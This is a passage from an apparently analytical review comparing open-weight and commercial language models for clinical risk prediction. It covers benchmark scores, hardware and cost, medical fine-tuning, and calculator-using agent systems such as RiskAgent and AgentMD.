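| Outcome and input | DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight, reasoning) | GPT-4o (commercial) | o3-mini-high (commercial, reasoning) |
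|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, discharge summary | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.940 | 0.975 |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 0.873 | 0.582 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Death, measurements | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.712 |
| Readmission, measurements | 0.627 | 0.739 | 0.627 | 0.633 |

In both pairs, the reasoning model did better on three tasks and much worse on the fourth. The results also depended on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 beat R1 on both tasks that use measurements when given the basic prompt.

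Step-by-step reasoning probably helps less with predicting outcomes than with calculator questions because there is no set procedure for working out whether a patient will return to hospital. Long reasoning can even make predictions worse if it leads the model to an extreme answer, as Jang and colleagues found with gpt-oss-120b.

R1's score of 0.582 for readmission looks odd beside its other scores. Its AUPRC for readmission was 0.563, about twice what random guessing would give, so it must have put many of the readmitted patients near the top of its ranking and ranked the rest badly. Missing predictions could produce this pattern, but that is a guess.

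### Large open-weight models against commercial ones

In the same table, the better open-weight model from DeepSeek and the better commercial model from OpenAI score within 0.02 of each other on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, predicting readmission from measurements, DeepSeek's R1 leads by 0.106. This lead is within the margin of error, which is about ±0.12 if the errors in the two scores are treated as independent. The margin is that wide because only 53 of the 200 test patients were readmitted.

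The later, published version of *ClinicRealm* added newer models. In predicting death from first-day notes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.9075, GPT-5 0.8975 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think 0.8842. Zhu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3.1-Think equalled or beat GPT-5 on MIMIC-IV measurements, and conclude that leading open-weight models match or exceed commercial ones.

The claim that the open-weight R1 matches the commercial GPT-5 is easier to defend than the claim that it exceeds it. R1's lead over GPT-5 is only 0.01. Its lead over GatorTron is larger, and a change in one patient's ranking could erase even that. A test this small could also miss a real difference of several hundredths in either direction. The result is still important because a hospital choosing between R1 and GPT-5 in 2025 had no good evidence that GPT-5 predicted deaths better.

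DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have 671 billion parameters each, almost ten times as many as LLaMA-3-70B. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. Developers usually release parameters at 16 or 8 bits each, and users can compress them further (quantisation), often to about 4 bits.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
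| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 14 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

These figures cover only the parameters, and a long patient record needs extra memory. A graphics card with 24 GB, such as the RTX 3090 that Zhu and colleagues used for some of their work, can hold a 27B model at 4 bits but not a 70B one. A 671B model needs several of the most expensive cards. Quantisation can also reduce accuracy, so a hospital should test the compressed version it plans to use rather than rely on scores for the original.

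It isn't clear whether Zhu and colleagues ran R1 locally to get the score of 0.9075. In the preprint, they used the DeepSeek models through DeepSeek's online service. The published version states that every model except OpenAI's ran locally, but the computer it lists for prompting models with first-day notes is a laptop with 24 GB of memory, too little to hold R1. This doesn't cast doubt on the score, but it means the study doesn't demonstrate the main attraction of an open-weight model, which is that patient data can stay inside the hospital. Using the model through its developer's online service sends the data outside, just as using a commercial model would.

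Some hospitals can run very large models themselves. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own premises and connected it to its patient records. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors mostly asked the model for summaries, information and draft notes. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The project provides no evidence about how well the model predicts risk.

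### Models that fit on modest hardware

For most hospitals, the relevant comparison is between a commercial model and an open-weight one with perhaps 7 to 70 billion parameters. There is less evidence on this comparison, and it is less encouraging, though it has improved in 2026.

Hou and colleagues compared two open-weight models of very different sizes, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 1,000 patients per test. With neither example patients nor retrieved medical texts in the prompt, their AUROCs were:

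| Outcome | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.763 | 0.666 |
| Death, MIMIC-III | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | 0.431 | 0.542 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-III | 0.422 | 0.498 |

The larger model's lead in predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV is well established, since almost 190 of those patients died. Size alone doesn't explain the lead, because gpt-oss-120b is also newer and a reasoning model. On the other three tests, the larger model did no better or did worse. Neither model predicted readmission much better than guessing, so there was little for a larger model to improve on.

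The same study includes Claude 3.5, a commercial model. Prompted without examples, Claude identified only 2.7% of the MIMIC-IV patients who died, compared with 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 47.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy ran in the opposite order, at 80.5% for Claude, 77.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 68.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These differences mostly reflect how readily each model predicts death. Hou and colleagues don't report an AUROC for Claude, so it is unclear whether it ranked patients by risk better than the open-weight models or just predicted death less often.

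Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of size more clearly. When Lee and colleagues tested how well models predict death, Qwen3.5-2B had an AUROC of 0.711 and Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.899. If that result holds at other hospitals, models that fit on a laptop may already be good enough to rank patients by risk of death.

Age matters as well as size. In CardioBench, the set of cardiology tasks from a Shanghai hospital, Li and colleagues tested two open-weight models and five commercial ones, all from 2026:

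| Model | Type | Average over 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 62.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial | 59.95 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Open-weight | 59.72 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Commercial | 59.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Commercial | 58.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | Open-weight | 57.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | Commercial | 53.16 |

Qwen 3.6 27B came third, less than 3 points behind GPT-5.4, and had the top score on four tasks. It also beat Qwen 3.5 397B, an older model in the same series with nearly 15 times as many parameters. On the group of tasks that includes risk scoring, it scored 67.10 and GPT-5.4 scored 70.42. That group also covers tasks such as treatment planning and medication advice, so these scores are indirect evidence about risk prediction. But they suggest that a model small enough for a single graphics card is no longer far behind the commercial models of its own year, which is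 very different from MedRisk's results.

A study in a working hospital was less favourable. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) concluded that small local models are suitable for basic tasks but not for complex reasoning or clinical decisions. They tested six open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on clinical tasks in French, according to the 2025 preprint by Xu, Pythoud and Thorball.

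The two results don't necessarily conflict. The preprint appeared in November 2025, so its models are at least several months older than Qwen 3.6 27B, and most text that models learn from is in English. Xu and colleagues' conclusion is also about hospital work in general, not how well predicted risks match outcomes. Still, it gives hospitals that don't work in English a good reason to run their own tests before trusting an English-language score.

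### Whether medical training helps

Specialised medical models seem to do worse than general ones on MedRisk. Meditron-70B scored 21 points below LLaMA-3-70B on risk groups and 10 points below it on numerical risks, and PMC-LLaMA-13B did worst of all. Liu and colleagues cite these two models to show how much text medical training can require, up to 80 billion tokens.

But this comparison is biased against medical training, because Meditron's developers started from Llama 2, which is a generation older than LLaMA-3-70B. The gap therefore includes Meta's improvements between the two. Khandekar and colleagues also pointed out that the released version of Meditron hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Isolating the effect of medical training would require comparing Meditron with Llama 2, which isn't in MedRisk.

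Other studies compare medical and general models that are more closely matched. In the *ClinicRealm* preprint, Zhu and colleagues tested both HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was built on. Buskila compared MedGemma 1.5 4B, Google's medical version of Gemma, with the general Gemma 3 4B. Testoni and Calixto's models are slightly less well matched, because the medical ones are based on Llama 3 and the general ones are Llama 3.1.

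| Medical model and general counterpart | Test | Medical | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Death, discharge summary (AUROC) | 0.838 | 0.884 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Readmission, discharge summary (AUROC) | 0.673 | 0.773 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Death, measurements, basic prompt (AUROC) | 0.732 | 0.707 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Readmission, measurements, basic prompt (AUROC) | 0.564 | 0.616 |
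| MedGemma 1.5 4B, Gemma 3 4B | Consumer health questions (score from 0 to 1) | 0.452 | 0.460 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B, Gemma 3 4B | Medication questions (score from 0 to 1) | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Exam questions in five specialties (accuracy) | 66.0% | 62.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, Llama-3.1-70B | Exam questions in five specialties (accuracy) | 75.9% | 79.6% |

None of these differences is clearly larger than its margin of error, assuming the errors are independent, so medical training probably makes little difference either way. It doesn't produce the huge loss that MedRisk suggests. Zhu and colleagues also found no advantage for medical models in predicting outcomes, and they note that developers usually tune these models to answer questions, which is a different task.

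Training on medical texts helps small models more than large ones. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B beat its general counterpart in all five specialties, while the 70B medical model lost to its counterpart in four of the five. Testoni and Calixto describe the same pattern across their results. A plausible reason is that a large general model has already learned most of what the medical texts contain, and a small one hasn't. But this evidence comes from exam questions, which are close to what medical models are trained on. There seem to be no published results yet on how well MedGemma, the best-known recent medical model, predicts patients' recorded outcomes.

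In Buskila's study, model size mattered more than medical training. The general Gemma 3 12B scored 0.580 and 0.735 on the two sets of questions, ahead of both 4B models. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest commercial model in its series, scored highest on both, at 0.733 and 0.760. Its lead over Gemma 3 12B is substantial on the first set but could easily be due to chance on the second. Another language model scored the answers, so these figures are less reliable than a count of right answers.

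### Training on the task itself

Training a model to predict a particular outcome from patient records, as distinct from training it on medical text, can improve its predictions substantially. In the *ClinicRealm* preprint, fine-tuning raised OpenBioLLM-8B's AUROC for readmission from 0.585 to 0.772 and that of a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.617 to 0.745. Qwen2.5-7B did not improve, and its AUROC fell slightly from 0.773 to 0.758. After fine-tuning, these three models and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B all scored between 0.745 and 0.778, although their scores had differed widely before.

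Those results may understate what fine-tuning can do. In the published version of *ClinicRealm*, the input limit that disadvantaged GatorTron applied to every fine-tuned model. If the preprint used the same limit, these models received at most the first page or so of each discharge summary. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.873 and the tiny Gemma-3-4B scored 0.852 without fine-tuning, perhaps largely because they also received the rest.

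Hou and colleagues' comparison includes a stronger example called KARE, a small language model that another team fine-tuned on patient records with the help of retrieved medical knowledge. For deaths in MIMIC-IV:

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| KARE (small, fine-tuned) | 94.1% | 73.2% |
| GraphCare (conventional predictor) | 91.5% | 57.8% |
| Claude 3.5 with a few examples | 84.5% | 15.8% |
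| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 77.9% | 24.2% |

KARE is ahead on both measures, so a different cut-off can't explain its lead over the others. Its lead and Gupta and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, which also improved greatly with training, suggest that a hospital with thousands of relevant patients would gain more from training a small open-weight model than from switching to a much larger one. However, KARE learned from reasoning that a commercial model had generated, so a team that copied the method exactly would still need a commercial service. A hospital with that many patients could also train a conventional predictor for much less money.

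### What else bears on the choice

When open-weight and commercial models are similarly accurate, the choice between them can depend on practical differences, of which privacy is usually the first. Hou and colleagues ran all their models locally, so no patient's record went to an outside company. Commercial models can also offer acceptable privacy in some cases. Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's models through a secure Microsoft service and had its usual human review of the data switched off. Whether this arrangement is enough depends on the law and the hospital's agreements, and some research datasets forbid it.

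A clearer advantage of open weights is that researchers can test the same model again. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5 under the names "chatgpt-4o-latest" and "gpt-5-chat-latest". Both names refer to whatever version is current, so nobody can be sure of repeating those experiments. They identify their copy of DeepSeek-R1 as version 250528, which is a fixed file. A fixed version matters most after a hospital has corrected a model's probabilities, because the correction applies only to the version it was fitted on. Some commercial services offer dated versions, which help until the company withdraws them.

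Whether an open-weight or a commercial model is cheaper depends on how many predictions the hospital needs. Suppose a server to run an open-weight model costs $40,000 over its life, including electricity and maintenance, and a commercial service charges 4 cents per prediction. The server becomes cheaper after a million predictions. A hospital that makes one prediction for each of 30,000 admissions a year would take about 33 years to make that many, which is longer than the server would last. One that updates the risk of 300 inpatients every hour would pass a million in less than five months. Real prices will differ from these and change quickly.

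Local hardware can also be slow, which affects testing as well as care. In Buskila's study, Gemma 3 12B generated 23.7 tokens a second and Gemma 3 4B generated 61. If a model as fast as Gemma 3 12B reasoned for 3,000 tokens, each prediction would take about two minutes, and testing 1,000 patients ten times each would take about two weeks with one reply at a time. A model that answered in 50 tokens would finish the same test in about six hours. Reasoning is therefore a bigger burden for a small hospital than for a large company, and it isn't clear that the extra time makes predictions of outcomes more accurate.

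Access to a model's internal probabilities is another reason to prefer open weights, but mainly for models that answer without reasoning first. Testoni and Calixto used these probabilities for a related purpose, to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be correct, and found that most methods relying on a single answer worked poorly. Asking the question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied worked better for nearly every model, including one with only three billion parameters. A tester can also do this with a commercial model, but it costs ten times as much as asking once.

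Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, reviewed how both kinds of model extract information from medical text. They found that commercial models were generally better at keeping to a strict output format and at complex reasoning, while open-weight models were easier to audit, adapt and keep under local control. Format matters for risk prediction because doctors can't use an unreadable answer. They recommend combining the two. For example, a local model could extract the relevant facts from a record and remove the patient's identity before a commercial model estimates the risk. The hospital would have to test the combination as a whole, since GPT-4 became less accurate when Brown and colleagues removed demographic details.

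Strict privacy rules also make the two kinds of model hard to compare. A hospital that isn't allowed to send records to an outside company can't run a commercial model on its own patients, so it can't measure how much accuracy it loses by using an open-weight one. It can compare the two on public or invented cases and hope the gap is similar for its own patients, or it can test the open-weight model against the calculator or trained predictor its doctors already use. The second test is more useful because it measures whether the model would improve on current practice.

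## Letting the model use a risk calculator

A hospital can also give the model risk calculators instead of asking it to predict from memory. The model then chooses a calculator, finds the inputs in the patient's record, passes them to software that does the calculation, and reads the result. The software does the arithmetic, which models handled worst in the SCORE2 study. A doctor can also verify a few inputs and a published formula much more easily than a page of reasoning.

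RiskAgent, which Liu and colleagues built alongside MedRisk, works this way. Its library holds the 387 MDCalc calculators behind MedRisk's questions.

### One patient's path through RiskAgent

A hypothetical 74-year-old man is in hospital with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. He is too breathless to leave the house alone but can wash and dress himself. His blood has a pH of 7.25 and very few eosinophils (a type of white blood cell), his X-ray shows consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid), and his heart rhythm is normal. How likely is he to die in hospital?

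1. **Retrieving.** An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, compares his description and the question with the name and description of every calculator. It passes on the five closest matches. In preliminary tests, the right calculator was among the five 99.8% of the time.
2. **Choosing.** A language model in a role called the Decider reads the five descriptions and picks one. Here it should pick DECAF, a score for this kind of flare-up.
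3. **Extracting inputs.** A second role, the Executor, gets a list of DECAF's inputs with the values each one allows, and fills them in from the description.
4. **Running.** The software gives the man one point each for breathlessness, low eosinophils, consolidation and acidic blood, and none for heart rhythm. His total is 4, which corresponds to a risk of about 31%.
5. **Answering.** The Decider writes a conclusion from that result, and the Executor matches it to one of the question's four options.
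6. **Reviewing.** A third role, the Reviewer, checks every stage. If it finds a mistake, it names the earliest faulty stage and the system restarts from there. After three attempts, the last available answer stands.

### What each part adds

The main version of RiskAgent uses LLaMA-3-8B, a small open-weight model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on MedRisk's training questions. This version scored 78.34% on risk groups and 76.33% on numerical risks, about 22 and 18 points above o1, the best model without tools.

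They added the parts one at a time to find out which ones produced the gain. Each cell gives the result for risk groups, then for numerical risks.

| Set-up | Right calculator | Right inputs | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B alone | | | 43.75% / 32.06% |
| With the calculator library | 82.06% / 78.49% | 35.06% / 32.71% | 57.95% / 46.59% |
| With Decider and Executor | 84.50% / 88.15% | 62.17% / 62.91% | 72.00% / 65.58% |
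| With Reviewer (full system) | 92.94% / 97.89% | 68.02% / 71.19% | 78.34% / 76.33% |

With only the library, the model usually found the right calculator but got the inputs right in about a third of cases. Dividing the work between two roles nearly doubled that share. The full system still extracted the right inputs for only 68.02% of the risk-group questions, although it chose the right calculator for 92.94% of them.

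The system also got the answer right more often than it got the inputs right. If the input figure is the share of cases with every input correct, the system answered at least 10% of the risk-group questions correctly despite a wrong input. Probably some of these were lucky guesses, and in others the input error was too small to change the risk group.

The table has no row for fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on MedRisk. Three older agent designs (setups where a language model plans steps and uses tools) scored between 51.14% and 54.30% on risk groups with the same 8B model. Comparing RiskAgent with these designs is fairer than comparing it with o1, but training may account for part of its lead here too.

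### Whether a small open model really beats the commercial ones

Liu and colleagues present RiskAgent as an 8B model that outperforms o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, and the scores support this on MedRisk. But the calculators in RiskAgent's library produced MedRisk's reference answers, so a system that picks the right calculator and fills it in correctly is guaranteed to match the reference. RiskAgent's model was also fine-tuned on other questions about nearly all the same calculators, while the commercial models had neither this training nor access to the calculators.

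The comparison is still useful to a hospital choosing between a plain chatbot and a calculator system, but it can't show that a small model is as good as a large one, because only the small model had the tools.

The same researchers provide a better test of that. They put both LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-4o into RiskAgent and ran them on MedCalc-Bench:

| Model | Alone | In RiskAgent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 16.43% | 27.32% |
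| GPT-4o | 46.13% | 67.71% |

With the same method, the commercial model scored 40 points higher, and the 8B model with calculators did worse than GPT-4o without them. GPT-4o's result may be an underestimate, because Krohn-Grimberghe lists it as a score on the original version of the test. Errors in that version's reference answers would limit even a perfect model to about 68%.

The pattern was different on MedRisk, where all the models used in RiskAgent gained between 17.04 and 44.27 points. LLaMA-3-8B had the largest gain, on numerical risks, and the ranges reported for the other models imply that a version of GPT-4o had the smallest. GPT-4o started higher and had less room to improve, but the contrast with MedCalc-Bench also suggests that the small model's training accounted for much of its gain on MedRisk.

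The privacy argument for the small model also has a weakness, because RiskAgent's retrieval step sends the patient's description to an OpenAI embedding model that runs only on outside servers. A hospital would have to replace that component to keep records on site.

### Newer models with the same tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-Pro*, ran five open-weight models and one commercial model, GPT-5-mini, through the same agent systems. Some cases needed one calculator, which the question named. Others needed several, and the question stated only a clinical goal, such as guiding treatment with blood thinners. In a third group of 62 cases, one calculator's result was an input to another. These are the shares of correct final scores in the team's own system for three of the models:

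| Model | One calculator | Several | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 80.15% | 59.53% | 75.80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 65.94% | 46.15% | 71.67% |
| GPT-5-mini (commercial) | 70.13% | 48.94% | 83.90% |

The open-weight gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-5-mini by about 10 points in the first two groups. But the team had tuned its system with gpt-oss-120b on the cases with several calculators, which may have helped that model. In MeNTi, an older agent system, GPT-5-mini led by 13 points on those same cases. On the one-calculator cases, gpt-oss-120b's score ranged from 55% to 80% depending on which of the four systems it used.

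GPT-5-mini is a small commercial model. *MedMCP-Calc* (January 2026) included the leading commercial models of the time and set harder tasks. Its 118 tasks use a database built from MIMIC-IV, with extra patient data that GPT-5 wrote to fit each task. A model has to query the database, choose the right calculators for the situation, and compute the results. It can search the web and run Python, but it gets no ready-made calculators.

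| Model | Right calculators | Right data | Right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (commercial) | 66.66% | 71.08% | 33.92% |
| GPT-5 (commercial) | 59.81% | 53.12% | 26.70% |
| GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | 51.89% | 50.06% | 15.59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 11.60% | 22.55% | 2.83% |
| CalcMate-30B (open-weight, trained for such tasks) | 65.66% | 75.31% | 20.07% |

Commercial models are clearly ahead when models can use a risk calculator. Training helped the open-weight models a lot, though. A 4-billion-parameter version of CalcMate got 3.08% of results right before training and 15.02% after, about level with GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion parameters.

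Many models hardly used the tools they were given. GPT-5 ran Python an average of 0.06 times per task, compared with 3.93 for Claude Opus 4.5, and most models almost never looked up a calculator's rules. Studies that give a model tools therefore need to report how often it used them.

### A small model that does only the reading

One way round the weaknesses of a small model is to give it less to do. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write software for MedCalc-Bench's 55 calculators in advance, working from published rules and correcting each program against eight examples. After that, the open-weight Qwen3-8B only has to extract the inputs from each note. Their October 2026 results are on MedCalc-Bench Verified:

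| Model | Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One solved example | 62.73% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | None | 69.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | Calculators written by GPT-5.5 | 83.73% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Calculators written by GPT-5.5 | 86.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | 86.24% |

Anthropic measured Claude's score itself, and the half-point difference from the best Qwen result is well within the margin of error. This comparison is much better evidence for small open-weight models than RiskAgent's MedRisk score, because the commercial model could run code too. Fine-tuning added only 3 points once the calculators were in place. GPT-5.5 is used only before new patients arrive, so a hospital could keep its notes on its own computers.

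The result depends on accurate calculators. When GPT-5.5 wrote them from memory and didn't correct them, they were right in only 74.45% of cases even with perfect inputs, compared with 94.91% for the final set. The team also tested only the 55 calculators it had prepared for, so a hospital that needs another one can't assume the same accuracy.

Of the best version's 146 wrong answers, 80 came from errors in the inputs and 66 from the calculators. In one input error, a 47-year-old man with chest pain had a note that mentioned diabetes, high blood pressure and atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model didn't infer high cholesterol from the drug, so it counted two risk factors instead of three. His HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event, came out as 4 instead of 5.

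A calculator error, by contrast, recurs, so repeated runs wouldn't reveal it. One program that converted doses between steroids searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, and it would do so for every patient taking hydrocortisone.

Stronger models may make fewer input errors. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 Verified cases that the mid-range GLM-4.6V got wrong even with the calculator's rules in its prompt. GPT-5.2, which had the rules, web search and other tools, solved 140 of them. Its accuracy on the whole test would be 94.7% if it also solved every case that GLM-4.6V got right, but nobody tested it on those cases.

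### Real patients' notes

Most of these tests use published case reports or invented patients. AgentMD, an early system described in *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is one of the few also tested on notes from ordinary hospital care. The researchers had GPT-4 turn research abstracts into 2,164 working calculators. They then wrote RiskQA, a set of 350 multiple-choice questions, from calculators they had checked by hand. GPT-4 scored 40.9% alone and 87.7% with the calculators. The weaker GPT-3.5 scored 54.6% with them, more than GPT-4 alone.

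RiskQA gives the model the same built-in advantage as MedRisk, because the library contains the source of every answer. The multiple-choice format also lets a model answer correctly with the wrong calculator. AgentMD picked the wrong calculator for 62 questions and still answered 26 of them (41.9%) correctly. The researchers suggest that different calculators often give similar results. But GPT-4 scored about the same with no calculator, so the wrong calculator may not have helped.

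In the published version, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran AgentMD with 16 common calculators on 698 emergency department notes from Yale. Physicians reviewed the five patients AgentMD ranked at highest risk on each calculator, 80 cases in all. They judged 80.6% of the patients eligible for the calculator, 10.6% ineligible and the rest partly eligible. Among the patients who were at least partly eligible, they rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. Fewer than half of the 80 cases therefore combined an eligible patient with a fully correct calculation, which is far below 87.7%, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

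Reviewing only the top five also skews the sample. Overestimating a patient's risk makes that patient more likely to be in the top five, while reviewers would never see a patient who was left out because their risk was underestimated.

The HEART score and a rule for neck injuries did worst, because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes. How a system handles missing values is partly a design choice. Under RiskAgent's instructions, the Executor must fill in every input with an allowed value, so it can enter "unknown" only if the calculator offers that option. Zhong and colleagues' system records a yes-or-no finding as "no" if the note doesn't mention it. AgentMD was supposed to calculate a best and a worst case when values were missing. That would be the most honest approach for the woman with pneumonia if her notes didn't record whether she was confused, because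 her CRB65 score could be 2 or 3, and her risk intermediate or high.

### When the calculator doesn't fit the patient

On MedRisk, models seem to choose the right calculator almost every time, but the library always contains the one that generated the question. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this step alone in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, using 100 multiple-choice questions about which calculator suits a situation. o1 scored 66.0% (95% interval 56.7% to 75.3%) and two human annotators averaged 79.5% (73.5% to 85.0%), so the intervals overlap slightly. About half of the best models' errors came from misunderstanding the question or the case, and only 7.1% came from not knowing the calculator.

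Sometimes no calculator suits a patient, and the right response is to give no score. Ye and colleagues argue that tests should credit a system for withholding a score in these cases, and that the system should pass the patient to a human. RiskAgent, however, always has to choose one of its five candidate calculators.

Even when a language model picks the right calculator and uses it correctly, the calculator's estimate can be wrong. For example, NICE's bands for CRB65 would still underestimate the risk of the German inpatients with 2 points. The model could in principle adjust the result for facts the formula leaves out, such as advanced cancer, but tests that treat the calculator's result as the correct answer can't show whether adjusting helps.

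Only recorded outcomes can settle that, and there is very little evidence of this kind. Jin and colleagues applied AgentMD to 9,822 admission notes from MIMIC-III and compared its results with GPT-4's own predictions of death in hospital. The comparison was possible for 604 calculators, each on the patients it applied to. AgentMD ranked patients better than GPT-4 alone with 113 of the calculators and no better with the other 491. Many of those 491 predict something else, such as death within four years, so their poor results here are unsurprising. But most calculators applied to fewer than 100 patients, so some of the 113 would come out ahead by luck.

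A hospital could run a more useful test on a single calculator that its doctors already use. For the same patients, it would record the model's prediction without the calculator, the calculator's result with inputs the model extracted, and the calculator's result with inputs a doctor entered, then compare all three with the patients' outcomes. If the doctor's inputs give clearly better predictions than the model's, the model is extracting the inputs poorly. If the calculator does badly even with the doctor's inputs, it doesn't suit those patients, and a better language model won't fix that.
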